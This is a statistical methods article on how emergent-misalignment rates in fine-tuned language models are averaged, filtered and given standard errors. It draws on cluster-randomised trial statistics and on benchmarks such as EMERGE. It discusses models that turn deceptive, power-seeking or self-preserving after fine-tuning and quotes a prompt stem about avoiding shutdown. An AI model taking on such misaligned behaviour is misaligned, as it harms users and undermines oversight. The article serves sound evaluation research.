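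Between doses 0.30 and 0.50, the cluster average with incoherent answers kept fell from 45.4% to 5.4%. Nadaf points out that the model had become incoherent, though someone who saw only these rates might conclude that it had recovered. The 5.4% still fairly measures how often the injected model produces a coherent misaligned reply. The 87.4% describes only the few replies that remained coherent, which may not resemble what the model would have written to the other prompts. A reader needs the coherent share alongside either rate. Even then, the conversion formula works only for row averages, so multiplying 87.4% by 4.7% gives 4.1%, not the published 5.4%.

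The alignment threshold can matter more than the denominator. In Nadaf's reference model, all the answers were coherent and more than four fifths scored 20 or 30 for alignment. Tan and colleagues' cut-off of 50 would count all of those answers as misaligned. The row average would then be above 80% before any near-domain answers are excluded, compared with 23.0% under Nadaf's rules. The two papers use different judges, so the rates from *Inoculation Prompting* aren't necessarily inflated by the same amount, but comparing the papers' rates would have little meaning.

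### Unequal and empty clusters

A filter can change the row average without changing how any prompt's remaining answers divide between aligned and misaligned. Take two invented prompts with 100 answers each, of which 40 are misaligned for prompt A and 10 for prompt B. Suppose a filter removes most of A's answers, aligned and misaligned in equal proportion, and none of B's:

| Answers left for A | Row average, removed answers dropped | Cluster average, removed answers dropped | Either average, removed answers kept |
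|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (40 misaligned) | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 20 (8 misaligned) | 15% | 25% | 9% |
| None | 10% | 10% (B only) | 5% |

In the second line, A still has a misaligned share of 40%, so the cluster average stays at 25%. The row average falls to 18/120 because A now has only 20 of the 120 remaining answers. Keeping the removed answers in the denominator keeps the clusters the same size but lowers A's misaligned share to 8%. Real filters can also remove misaligned answers more often than aligned ones, which would change the cluster average too.

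The choice of average may have affected the overall scores in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. The insecure model's scores on the eight questions have a plain mean of 81.9, but its published overall score is 84.1. For the secure model, the plain mean is 94.8 and the published score is 95.7. Averaging over answers would give a higher score than the plain mean if filtering had removed more answers from the low-scoring questions, for instance because the model replied with irrelevant code. Separate evaluation runs could also explain the difference. *Inoculation Prompting* describes its rate as the mean probability of misaligned answers across all eight questions, which could mean either average, and the two can differ after filtering.

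In the last line of the table, prompt A has no valid answers left, so its misaligned share is 0/0. If A is left out, the cluster average covers only B. Setting A's share to zero assumes that the missing answers would all have been aligned. If A's true share could be anything from 0% to 100%, the cluster average could be anything from 5% to 55%. An evaluator can report that range, or at least the number of prompts with no valid answers. At dose 0.50, the 11 misaligned answers to the standard questions came from at most eight of Nadaf's 83 prompts, and the other 22 coherent answers came from at most 22 more, so at least 53 prompts had no coherent answer.

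Empty clusters are most common when each prompt gets a single answer. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tests models during training on 72 questions from Betley and colleagues, with one answer per question. It divides the number of misaligned answers by the number of scoreable ones and flags a model as dangerous if the rate exceeds 6%. The training settings were chosen so that about 20% of answers would be unscoreable by the end of training, which empties about 14 of the 72 clusters. Five misaligned answers trigger the flag when all 72 are scoreable, but four are enough when only 58 are. Different questions can also drop out at different checkpoints (saved stages of training), which could by itself raise or lower the rate.

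### Broader question sets

Returning to the 48 pre-registered questions is one way to reduce the dependence on eight. Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, asked each of the 48 questions 15 times and reported results by category. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on ordinary datasets such as customer support and fiction. With the original judge instructions, many answers counted as misaligned only because they drifted into the style or subject of the training data. Hao and Andrews then told the judge what the model had been trained on and asked it to look for a general change of character. The misalignment rates fell, and the remaining misaligned answers were confined to certain kinds of question. Jan Betley replied that manual checks may be enough to establish whether emergent misalignment exists, but comparing its strength between models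 requires ruling out differences in this kind of drift.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* replaces the questions with 240 unfinished sentences, 30 in each of eight categories such as deception, power seeking and self-preservation. The model completes each one three times. Because the design is balanced, averaging by answer, by prompt or by category gives the same result as long as every answer is included. On GPT-4o, the difference between the insecure and secure models was 0.60 standard deviations, compared with 0.78 on the original eight questions. The paper attributes the smaller effect to the lack of after-the-fact selection. Its prompts are meant to be neutral, though one begins "To avoid being shut down, I'm willing to", which assumes a wish to avoid shutdown.

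The most developed proposal is EMERGE, a benchmark that Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. It has 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous content. For each behaviour, the researchers remove items on the same subject as the fine-tuning data and pool the rest, so that small subsets don't get too much weight. They then weight the behaviours equally in the average, even if some lost many more items than others. If a behaviour has fewer than 100 items left, they drop it for that training dataset.

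The denominator depends on the behaviour. Refusing to give dangerous instructions is a good outcome, so refusals stay in the denominator there. For hallucination, a refusal leaves no claim to check, and the researchers exclude it. If $r_b$ is the rate of behaviour $b$ before fine-tuning and $r'_b$ the rate afterwards, its score is the increase as a share of the largest possible increase:

$$\Delta_b = \frac{r'_b - r_b}{1 - r_b}$$

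Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets each and compared the EMERGE results with those from the older questions. Across the resulting 104 models, the EMERGE average had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the rate on Betley's eight questions and 0.90 with the rate on all 56 questions. The eight questions therefore give a reasonable idea of how much behaviour changed overall, but are much less informative about which behaviours changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the older questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Models trained on insecure code averaged 0% on the eight questions but had a discrimination score of 0.18.

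Equal weighting of behaviours is still a choice of weights. Deception was already common before fine-tuning, at 46% to 70%, so the formula multiplies each percentage point of increase by between 1.9 and 3.3. Google's Gemma-3-12B ranks as more susceptible than Qwen3-32B, with an average of 0.220 against 0.197. The order reverses without deception, as the means of the other seven published scores are 0.151 and 0.169. The weights also change when behaviours are missing for some datasets, which is why Llama-3.3-70B has an overall average of 0.306 while its eight behaviour scores average 0.292.

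The benchmark's intervals come from resampling items within each behaviour, and the interval for Gemma-3-12B is only 0.213 to 0.225. This method treats the eight behaviours as fixed and leaves out variation between fine-tuning runs. That is reasonable for a score defined as the average of these eight behaviours, but the interval would be far too narrow for a claim about misaligned behaviour in general.

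## A hospital trial that shows which question each average answers

Medical statisticians face the same choice of average in cluster-randomised trials, where researchers assign whole hospitals, schools or villages to a treatment and measure the people in them. The analysis can give equal weight to every patient or to every hospital. The two averages answer different questions, so statisticians treat them as different estimands, the term for the quantities a study sets out to measure.

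### The TRIGGER trial

The TRIGGER trial compared two rules for giving blood to patients with acute bleeding in the upper gut. Doctors gave a transfusion when a patient's haemoglobin fell below 80 grams per litre under the restrictive rule, or below 100 under the liberal rule. The researchers randomised six hospitals rather than individual patients. Each hospital enrolled between 91 and 201 patients.

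Kahan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials*, reanalysed 17 outcomes from the trial. They estimated the effect of the restrictive rule with equal weight for each patient (the participant-average effect) and with equal weight for each hospital (the cluster-average effect). Four of the outcomes show the range of results, with 95% intervals in brackets:

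| Outcome | Participant-average effect | Cluster-average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Days in hospital (difference) | −1.35 (−2.18 to −0.53) | −1.33 (−2.31 to −0.35) |
| Patients' rating of their own health (difference) | 4.15 (−3.37 to 11.66) | 2.84 (−7.37 to 13.04) |
| Further bleeding in hospital (odds ratio) | 0.48 (0.12 to 2.01) | 0.43 (0.10 to 1.84) |
| Clots or blocked blood supply in hospital (odds ratio) | 0.43 (0.07 to 2.48) | 0.33 (0.06 to 1.77) |

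An odds ratio below 1 means the event was less common under the restrictive rule. The two estimates were close for most outcomes but differed by more than 10% for five of the 17. The largest gap was in patients' health ratings, where the cluster-average effect was 32% smaller.

Chance could explain much of this. The two estimates for health ratings are 1.3 points apart, while their intervals are 15 and 20 points wide. In a simulation where hospital size had no bearing on results, Kahan and colleagues found a gap that large 19% of the time. Five or more gaps above 10% occurred 4.8% of the time. They argue that chance would produce gaps in both directions, whereas the cluster-average figure was lower in all five cases. But a lower figure for health ratings or quality of life means less benefit from the restrictive rule, while an odds ratio further below 1 means more benefit. The cluster average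 therefore made the restrictive rule look worse on two of the five outcomes and better on the other three, which weakens their argument. The two outcomes on which the rule looked worse also had 46% of their data missing.

TRIGGER is therefore only suggestive evidence that hospital size mattered. Whether or not it did, the participant-average effect was the relevant one, because the researchers wanted to know what would happen to patients if hospitals switched from one rule to the other.

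### The two estimands

Kahan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials*, describe the participant-average effect as how well a treatment works for the average participant, and the cluster-average effect as how well it works for the average cluster. The formulas in *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* start from two possible outcomes for each patient. Let $Y_{ic}(1)$ be the outcome that patient $i$ in hospital $c$ would have under the new treatment, and $Y_{ic}(0)$ the outcome under the old one. With $m_c$ patients in the hospital, its average effect is

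$$d_c = \frac{1}{m_c}\sum_{i=1}^{m_c}\left[Y_{ic}(1) - Y_{ic}(0)\right]$$

and the two estimands over $C$ hospitals are

$$\text{participant-average effect} = \frac{\sum_c m_c\,d_c}{\sum_c m_c}, \qquad \text{cluster-average effect} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c d_c$$

The participant-average and cluster-average effects are the row average and the cluster average, with a hospital's effect $d_c$ in place of a prompt's misaligned share $p_c$. In the 2022 paper's invented example, three hospitals have 10 patients each and an effect of 5, and three have 100 patients each and an effect of 1. The participant-average effect is (30 × 5 + 300 × 1)/330, or about 1.4, and the cluster-average effect is 3.

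The two effects are equal when the hospitals are all the same size or when hospital size and treatment effect are uncorrelated. *Evaluating Informative Cluster Size in Cluster Randomized Trials* (Blette, Kahan and colleagues, 2025) derives this condition from the same covariance identity that applies to prompts. Size can be informative because outcomes differ between small and large hospitals, or because the treatment effect does. If large hospitals have sicker patients but the treatment lowers mortality by two percentage points everywhere, both averages of the effect are two points.

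A single model's misalignment rate is an outcome, so it depends on the weights whenever row counts are informative. A difference between two models is less sensitive to the weights. If both models answer the same prompts the same number of times and one is 10 points worse on every prompt, the difference is 10 points under either weighting. The difference depends on the weights only if the gap between the models is larger or smaller on heavily sampled prompts. For Nadaf's injected and fine-tuned models, the gap was smaller on those prompts.

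Odds ratios can change with the averaging method even when they are the same on every prompt. Suppose model X gives misaligned answers 90% of the time on one prompt and 50% on another, while model Y's rates are 50% and 10%. On each prompt, X's rate is 40 points higher and the odds ratio is 9. With 90 rows for the first prompt and 10 for the second, the row averages are 86% for X and 46% for Y, and the cluster averages are 70% and 30%. The difference is 40 points either way, but the odds ratio is 7.2 by row and 5.4 by cluster. Differences in percentage points are therefore easier to compare between evaluations with different sampling plans.

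For a single rate, the row average is the probability of getting a misaligned response when drawing at random from the whole pool of responses. The cluster average is the probability when first drawing a prompt, with every prompt equally likely, and then drawing one of its responses at random. The row average therefore measures how often responses in the pool are misaligned, and the cluster average measures how often the model misbehaves on a typical prompt in the set.

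Seaman, Pavlou and Copas (2014), in *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative*, make the same distinction between all members of the clusters and typical members. One of their examples is dental health, where patients with fewer teeth tend to have teeth in worse condition. Suppose, as an extreme invented case, that one patient has 28 sound teeth and another has four decayed ones. Then 12.5% of the teeth are decayed (4/32), but the average of the two patients' decay rates is 50%. A dentist ordering materials for fillings needs the share of teeth, while someone studying how patients look after their teeth would want the average over patients.

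### Hospital sizes and row counts

The comparison with hospitals is limited because a hospital's size doesn't depend on the trial, while the evaluator usually chooses the number of responses to a prompt. A hospital's size also often goes with other facts, such as the experience of its staff or the kinds of patients it treats. Asking a model a question 50 times instead of four gives a more precise estimate of how often it answers badly, but doesn't change how often it does so.

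A prompt's row count can still be correlated with its misaligned share. An evaluator may sample well-known questions more heavily because earlier models answered them badly, or add samples wherever the first few answers look alarming. A filter can also remove more answers from some prompts than from others. In 2022, Kahan and colleagues pointed out a similar problem in trials. Hospitals that treat patients better may also be better at recruiting them, so the number of patients at each hospital partly reflects how the researchers ran the trial.

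*Inference for Cluster Randomized Experiments with Non-ignorable Cluster Sizes* analyzes experiments in which researchers choose how many people to measure in each cluster. In its example, half the schools in a state have 40 pupils and half have 10. A treatment raises the outcome by 1 for every pupil in a large school and lowers it by 2 for every pupil in a small one. The average effect over schools is −0.5, and the average over pupils is (40 × 1 − 10 × 2)/50, or 0.4. If the researchers measure 10 pupils in each large school and five in each small one, pooling them gives (10 × 1 − 5 × 2)/15, or 0, which matches neither average. Other sampling plans could give estimates from about −1.7 to 0.93.

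The pooled average equals the average over schools if the researchers measure the same number of pupils in every school, and the average over pupils if they measure the same fraction of pupils in every school. Under any other sampling plan, they can recover the average over pupils by weighting each school's average by its true enrolment. The same paper surveyed the cluster-randomised experiments that one economics journal published from 2018 to 2022 and found that up to a third used an analysis that didn't necessarily recover either average.

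A prompt in a test set often has no true size for the weights to restore. Unless the evaluator knows how often people ask the question, the only size available is the number of responses sampled. The row average then correctly describes the responses collected but may not estimate anything outside the experiment. Nadaf's eight standard questions had 57% of the weight in the row average, and there is no reason to think they make up that share of anyone's real use of the model.

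### When to weight by row, by prompt or by use

The row average is most justified when row counts reflect real use. If an evaluator draws responses at random from a chatbot's logs and groups them by prompt, a prompt that users send 1,000 times a day will have about 10 times as many rows as one they send 100 times. The row average then estimates the share of responses users receive that are misaligned. Averaging by prompt would ignore how often users send each prompt and let rare prompts dominate the result.

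Kahan and colleagues reasoned similarly in 2022 about which average to use in a trial of a programme to improve emergency abdominal surgery. They recommend the participant average for deaths within 90 days because it shows how many lives the programme would save. They suggest the cluster average may be more relevant when the outcome is whether a senior surgeon is present, because it measures whether hospitals changed their practice.

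Equal weight per prompt is the better choice when row counts reflect budget or convenience. Suppose one laboratory samples its 20 favourite questions 100 times each and the rest five times each, while another samples every question 30 times. If both use the same prompts, model and scoring rules, their cluster averages estimate the same quantity, but their row averages don't. Equal weights also suit a prompt list designed to cover different situations, where the evaluator wants to know how widely a model misbehaves and has no reason to count one situation more than another.

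The evaluator can also choose the weights directly. *Saturation in G* defines a broad class of estimands in which each cluster has a weight $\lambda_c$. Applied to a misalignment rate, this gives

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\sum_c \lambda_c\,p_c}{\sum_c \lambda_c}$$

Setting $\lambda_c = m_c$ gives the row average, and setting $\lambda_c = 1$ gives the cluster average. Setting $\lambda_c$ to a prompt's expected share of use gives an estimate of how often users would see misaligned answers, regardless of how many times the evaluator sampled each prompt.

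Take the three invented prompts from the start, which had a row average of 40% and a cluster average of 30%. Suppose the developer expects 5% of real requests to resemble A, 15% to resemble B and 80% to resemble C:

| Prompt | Rows | Misaligned share | Expected use | Contribution to the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50% | 5% | 2.5 points |
| B | 30 | 30% | 15% | 4.5 points |
| C | 10 | 10% | 80% | 8.0 points |

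The usage-weighted rate is 15%, below both of the other averages. It is also less precise, because most of the weight falls on the prompt with only 10 rows. With the prompts held fixed, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{0.05^2 \times \frac{0.25}{60} + 0.15^2 \times \frac{0.21}{30} + 0.80^2 \times \frac{0.09}{10}} = 0.077$$

or 7.7 points, compared with 4.7 for the other two averages. If the evaluator had instead divided the 100 samples in proportion to use, with 5, 15 and 80 rows, the standard error would be about 3.4 points. The plain row average would then estimate the usage-weighted rate without any reweighting.

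Usage weights give an accurate rate only if the usage forecast is accurate. If A turned out to be 25% of requests and C 60%, the rate would be 23%. Past use is also a poor guide to deliberate misuse, since people who want harmful answers will look for the prompts that produce them. An evaluator worried about such users needs the rates on the worst prompts, because any of these averages can be low even when those rates are high.

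Researchers running medical trials are now advised to state their weights when they describe a study. *CRT-Estimands Framework* (Kahan, Bretz and colleagues, 2026) extends the existing guidance to cluster-randomised trials, drawing on a three-round survey of 73 participants and a meeting of 22 experts. Under the framework, researchers should specify how they weight individuals and clusters, and they may use other schemes, such as equal weight for each month within a hospital. *Use of estimands in cluster randomised trials* (Bi, Copas and Kahan, 2026) reviews 73 trials published between October 2023 and January 2024. None described its estimand, and in 46 of them (63%) the reviewers couldn't work out which average the researchers wanted. Only three reported the number of individuals in each cluster, which a reader would need to convert one average into the other.

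### Near-duplicate prompts

Equal weight per prompt is also partly arbitrary, because it depends on what counts as one prompt, as with the paraphrases in Nadaf's prompt set. If the list contains prompt A in four wordings, each with a misaligned share of 50%, and B and C once each, with shares of 30% and 10%, the average over the six entries is (4 × 50 + 30 + 10)/6, or 40%. Treating the four wordings as one prompt brings it back to 30%. The same question arises in trials, and the 2026 framework discusses hospitals and schools that merge or split during a study. A hospital that splits in two would count twice in a cluster average, although its patients are the same people.

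This objection is correct, so a cluster average needs a rule for what counts as one prompt. The row average is still just as arbitrary, because it depends on how often the evaluator sampled each prompt. An evaluator can limit the problems regrouping causes by fixing the groups before seeing any results and publishing them with the prompts, so that others can try a different grouping.

It is often better to assign weight to each underlying question first and then divide it among that question's wordings. If A, B and C each get a third, each of A's four wordings gets a twelfth, and the rate stays at 30% even if the evaluator adds a fifth wording with the same misaligned share. The evaluator still has to judge which wordings express the same question. But if the list came from user logs and A appeared four times because people ask it four times as often, the evaluator should keep the duplicates'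 weight instead of merging them.

### Why a hierarchical model doesn't settle the choice

Researchers often analyse clustered data with a mixed-effects (or hierarchical) model. For misalignment rates, a simple version treats each prompt's underlying share as a random deviation from an overall mean and each response as a further deviation from the prompt's share. The model accounts for the similarity of responses to the same prompt and produces a single overall rate. Using it doesn't avoid the choice between averages, because fitting the model determines how much weight each prompt gets in that rate.

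Let $\tau^2$ be the variance between prompts and $\sigma^2$ the variance within them. The intracluster correlation $\rho = \tau^2/(\tau^2 + \sigma^2)$ measures how alike two responses to the same prompt are. The observed share for a prompt with $m_c$ rows then varies around the overall mean with variance

$$\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{m_c} = (\tau^2 + \sigma^2)\,\frac{1 + (m_c - 1)\rho}{m_c}$$

To estimate the mean as precisely as possible, the model weights each prompt by the inverse of this variance, so the weights are proportional to

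$$\frac{m_c}{1 + (m_c - 1)\rho}$$

*Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* gives the same weights for hospitals. When $\rho$ is 0, they equal the row counts and the result is the row average. When $\rho$ is 1, every response to a prompt is the same, extra responses add nothing, and the result is the cluster average. For the three invented prompts, values in between give rates that match neither:

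| Intracluster correlation $\rho$ | Weights of A, B and C | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60%, 30%, 10% | 40.0% |
| 0.02 | 50%, 35%, 15% | 36.9% |
| 0.1 | 40%, 36%, 24% | 33.2% |
| 0.5 | 34%, 34%, 32% | 30.5% |
| 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 30.0% |

The weights are efficient if all prompts share the same expected rate regardless of their row counts. When row counts are informative, the model gives some prompts too much weight for either estimand, and adding more prompts does not remove the bias. The result can fall outside the range between the two averages. In the earlier example, where A, B and C had misaligned shares of 20%, 90% and 10%, the row average and the cluster average were both 40%, but these weights with $\rho$ = 0.1 give 42.4%.

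The analyst also estimates $\rho$ from the data, so the weights can change with the outcome. Two language models tested on identical prompts could have different intracluster correlations. Separate mixed models would then weight the prompts differently for each language model, and part of the difference between the two rates could come from the weights.

Generalised estimating equations have the same problem when the analyst specifies an exchangeable correlation, which treats every pair of responses in a cluster as equally correlated. Analysts usually use these equations with standard errors that allow for clustering, but those standard errors correct only the width of the confidence interval, not the weights.

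The RESTORE trial compared a sedation protocol with usual care for 2,449 children on ventilators in 31 intensive care units, which enrolled between 12 and 272 children each. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* reanalysed one side effect, noisy breathing after removal of the breathing tube. The odds ratio was 1.65 with equal weight per child (*p* = 0.04) and 1.38 with equal weight per unit (*p* = 0.17). Exchangeable estimating equations, which researchers often use to estimate the participant-average effect, gave a value between the two, 1.57 (*p* = 0.06). The odds ratio was 2.26 in the seven largest units and 1.15 in the rest, though this difference could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.21). In TRIGGER, the mixed-model estimate of the effect on health ratings was 3.23, also between the participant average of 4.15 and the cluster average of 2.84.

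Researchers rarely check for this problem. Of the 73 trials that Bi and colleagues reviewed, 37 used a mixed model or exchangeable estimating equations, and only one of those 37 also ran an analysis that stays valid when cluster size is informative.

It is not safe to test for informative size first and use the mixed model only if the test finds nothing. Blette and colleagues simulated this procedure with 100 clusters. When size was mildly or moderately informative, the test often missed it, and the procedure gave biased estimates and too many false positives. They developed their tests to check the assumption behind a mixed model, and they advise against using them to choose the method.

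The simplest remedy is to calculate the chosen average directly and use a standard error that allows for clustering. An analyst who needs a mixed model, for instance to adjust for other variables, can follow the method in *Saturation in G*. The analyst adds cluster size to the model, along with a term that lets the treatment effect vary with size, then uses the fitted model to predict every individual's outcome under each treatment and averages the predictions with the chosen weights. For a cluster average, the analyst must also weight the data by the inverse of cluster size when fitting the model. *Saturation in G* proves that the estimate approaches the intended average as the number of clusters grows, even if the true relationship with size is not a straight line.

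## Reading-comprehension benchmarks and the clustered standard error

Miller's 2024 paper brought the clustered standard error into language-model evaluation. Its most striking example is DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misreads one passage can get a dozen questions wrong. For an Anthropic model's DROP score, Miller found a standard error of 0.44 points when treating every question as independent and 1.34 points when grouping the questions by passage. The same problem is more severe for an evaluator who samples each prompt 50 times.

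### The naive and clustered formulas

Let $s_i$ be the score of row $i$, which is 1 for a misaligned response and 0 for any other, and let $\bar s$ be the average over all $n$ rows. The naive standard error assumes that the rows are independent:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{naive}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}$$

The clustered standard error adds a term for each pair of rows from the same cluster. Let $e_i$ be the deviation of row $i$ from the overall average, and count each pair in both orders. Then

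$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \text{SE}_{\text{naive}}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{\substack{i\neq j\\ \text{same cluster}}} e_i\,e_j$$

Each product, or cross-term, is positive if both rows lie on the same side of the average and negative if they lie on opposite sides. When rows from the same prompt tend to agree, the positive products outweigh the negative ones and the standard error grows. When the rows are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the standard error is about the same as the naive one.

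Take four invented prompts with three responses each. Half the rows are misaligned, so every row is 0.5 above or below the average:

| Prompt | Responses (1 = misaligned) | Sum of cross-terms |
|---|---|---|
| D | 1, 1, 1 | +1.5 |
| E | 1, 1, 0 | −0.5 |
| F | 1, 0, 0 | −0.5 |
| G | 0, 0, 0 | +1.5 |

The naive variance is 12 × 0.25/(12 × 11), or 0.0227, which gives a standard error of 15.1 percentage points. The cross-terms sum to 2.0, which adds 2.0/12², or 0.0139, to the variance. The clustered standard error is therefore √(0.0227 + 0.0139), or 19.1 points.

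Nobody needs to list the pairs in practice. Adding up the deviations within each cluster and then squaring the total produces the same cross-terms, so the appendix to Miller's paper arrives at a formula that needs only each prompt's row count and misaligned share:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c m_c^2\,(p_c-\bar s)^2}$$

For the four prompts, this gives 18.6 points instead of 19.1. The first term of the main formula has $n(n-1)$ where the appendix has $n^2$, but the difference is negligible with a few hundred rows.

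### Intracluster correlation and the design effect

With equal clusters, a single number describes the effect of grouping. Let $v$ be the variance of one row and $\rho$ the intracluster correlation, so that two rows from the same prompt have covariance $\rho v$. The average of $m$ rows from one prompt then has variance

$$\frac{m\,v + m(m-1)\,\rho v}{m^2} = \frac{v}{m}\left[1+(m-1)\rho\right]$$

Averaging over $C$ independent prompts divides this by $C$. Independent rows would give $v/(Cm)$, so clustering multiplies the variance by the design effect:

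$$\text{design effect} = 1+(m-1)\rho$$

If $\rho$ is 0, the design effect is 1 and the effective sample size is the number of rows. If $\rho$ is 1, all the responses to a prompt agree, the design effect is $m$, and the variance is $v/C$, as if the evaluator had sampled each prompt once. The standard error grows by a factor of the square root of the design effect.

The formula also helps explain why Miller's three benchmarks gave such different results. RACE-H is another reading test, and MGSM consists of 250 mathematics problems in 10 languages. The last column below is the value of $\rho$ that would produce the measured ratio if all clusters had the average size:

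| Benchmark | Questions per cluster | Clustered error | Naive error | Ratio | Implied $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 16.4 | 1.34 | 0.44 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 10 | 1.62 | 0.86 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3.3 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 1.10 | 0.09 |

For DROP, the calculation is (3.05² − 1)/(16.4 − 1), or about 0.54. This is somewhat too high if passages differ in their number of questions, because passages with many questions contribute more than their share of pairs. DROP's 9,622 questions carry about as much information as 1,030 independent ones (9,622/3.05²). Miller concludes that the intervals in Meta's report on its Llama 3 models are probably too narrow for reading-comprehension tests.

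Even a modest correlation within clusters can noticeably increase the standard error when clusters are large. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated 250 clusters of 8 to 24 questions under three settings. The clustered standard error averaged 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1 times the unclustered one, which implies intracluster correlations of about 0.1 to 0.2. The same paper shows that a hierarchical model with one random effect per cluster reproduces Miller's cross-terms when the correlation is the same in every cluster. In an early version of the simulation, however, the software estimated the variance between clusters as zero, so the fitted model showed no clustering. Miller's formula avoids this failure because it is calculated directly from the rows.

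### Fifty samples per prompt

Nadaf's results give a rough estimate of $\rho$ for misalignment. For the insecure-code model that gave 21 misaligned answers out of 400, with 50 answers per question, clustering multiplied the variance by about 20. That implies a correlation of about (20 − 1)/49, or 0.39, although one question accounts for nearly all of it.

The reference model is better evidence because it covers 83 prompts. Its interval of 21.3% to 34.6% corresponds to a standard error of 3.4 points and a variance of 0.095 among the observed shares. Part of that variance is noise from having only 12 or 150 rows per prompt. Let $\tau^2$ again be the variance of the prompts' true shares. A single row has a variance of 0.277 × 0.723, or 0.200, and the mean of $1/m_c$ is 0.076, so

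$$\tau^2 + 0.076\,(0.200-\tau^2) = 0.095$$

This gives $\tau^2$ = 0.086 and $\rho$ = 0.086/0.200 = 0.43. Tests of AI agents show similar values. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran most of their systems 64 times per question. They found correlations of 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests retrieving and combining facts, and 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use.

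Suppose an evaluator samples 100 prompts 50 times each, 20% of the 5,000 responses are misaligned, and $\rho$ is 0.4. The naive standard error is √(0.16/5,000), or 0.57 points, which gives a 95% interval of 18.9% to 21.1%. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.4, or 20.6, so the clustered standard error is 2.6 points and the interval runs from 15% to 25%. For a claim about other prompts of this kind, the 5,000 responses are as informative as about 243 independent ones, and sampling the same prompts more times could not raise that figure above 250 ($C/\rho$).

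### Why more samples stop helping

Miller splits the variance of a score into variation between questions and variation within them. In the notation for prompts, with $\sigma^2$ again the variance within them:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{rate}) = \frac{1}{C}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\right)$$

Extra samples reduce only the second part. Miller's example has true shares spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes $\tau^2$ equal to 1/12 and $\sigma^2$ equal to 1/6. Two samples per question instead of one cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of samples can cut it by more than two thirds. In general the most that resampling can remove is a fraction $1-\rho$, or 60% in the misalignment example:

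| Samples per prompt | Standard error, 100 prompts | Naive standard error for the same rows | Standard error, 5,000 rows in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 points | 4.0 points | 0.6 points |
| 5 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| 500 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 8.0 |

The naive error keeps shrinking as the evaluator adds samples, even though the estimate barely becomes more precise. The last column shows the same number of responses spread over fewer and fewer prompts. Mustahsan and colleagues split the variance the same way and reach the same conclusion, that with a fixed number of runs the evaluator should use as many questions as possible. They also offer a standard error that pools all the runs as if they were independent, which Miller warns against. With 64 runs per question and correlations of 0.30 to 0.77, the pooled formula would make the standard error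 4.5 to 7 times too small for a claim about new questions.

New prompts usually cost more than new samples, since someone has to write and check them. If a prompt costs $k$ times as much as a response, minimising the variance for a given budget gives

$$m = \sqrt{k\,\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

With $\rho$ = 0.4, the most efficient number of samples per prompt is five or six if a prompt costs 20 times as much as a response, and about 12 if it costs 100 times as much. Fifty would be the most efficient only if a prompt cost more than 1,600 times as much. An evaluator may still want 50 to estimate the rate on each prompt or to catch rare behaviour.

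Setting the temperature to zero is a poor way to reduce the standard error. The model gives essentially the same answer every time, which removes the variance within prompts, but Miller shows that this can increase the variance between them. In the example with evenly spread shares, a true-or-false question at temperature zero always gets the more likely answer, so every share becomes 0 or 1 and the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The standard error is then as large as with one ordinary sample per question, and resampling can no longer reduce it. The average can also shift, and a misalignment rate measured this way describes a setting that users may never encounter.

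Repeated samples are more useful for comparing two models on the same prompts. Prompts that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so much of the variation between prompts cancels in the difference. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that the remaining noise usually came more from the sampled answers than from the choice of questions. For two training runs from the same checkpoint, compared on a coding benchmark, the questions contributed about a sixth as much noise as the answers. Whether misalignment rates behave the same way depends on how similar the models are. Nadaf's injected and fine-tuned models, for example, differed by 36 points on one group of prompts and 16 on the other.

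### A standard error for each average

Miller's formula measures every deviation from $\bar s$, which is the row average, and the standard error it produces belongs to that average. The cluster average needs its own:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{cluster average}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt C}\sqrt{\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_c (p_c-\bar p)^2}$$

This is the standard deviation of the prompts' shares divided by the square root of the number of prompts. The formula does not use row counts, and it needs no separate term for sampling noise within prompts because that noise already contributes to the spread of the observed shares.

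If all clusters have the same size, the two averages are equal and their standard errors differ only by a factor of $\sqrt{C/(C-1)}$. For prompts D to G, the shares are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the formula gives 21.5 points, which is 18.6 × √(4/3). With 100 prompts, the factor is 1.005, which is negligible.

When clusters differ in size, the row average and the cluster average have different standard errors. Suppose prompts A, B and C have 60, 30 and 10 rows, and the row average is 40%. The rows' deviations from that average sum to 6 for A, −3 for B and −3 for C, so the clustered standard error is √(36 + 9 + 9)/100, or 7.3 points. The cluster average is 30%, and its standard error is 0.2/√3, or 11.5 points. Bootstrapping gave standard errors of 9.7 and 9.4 points, which shows how unreliable the formulas are with very few clusters.

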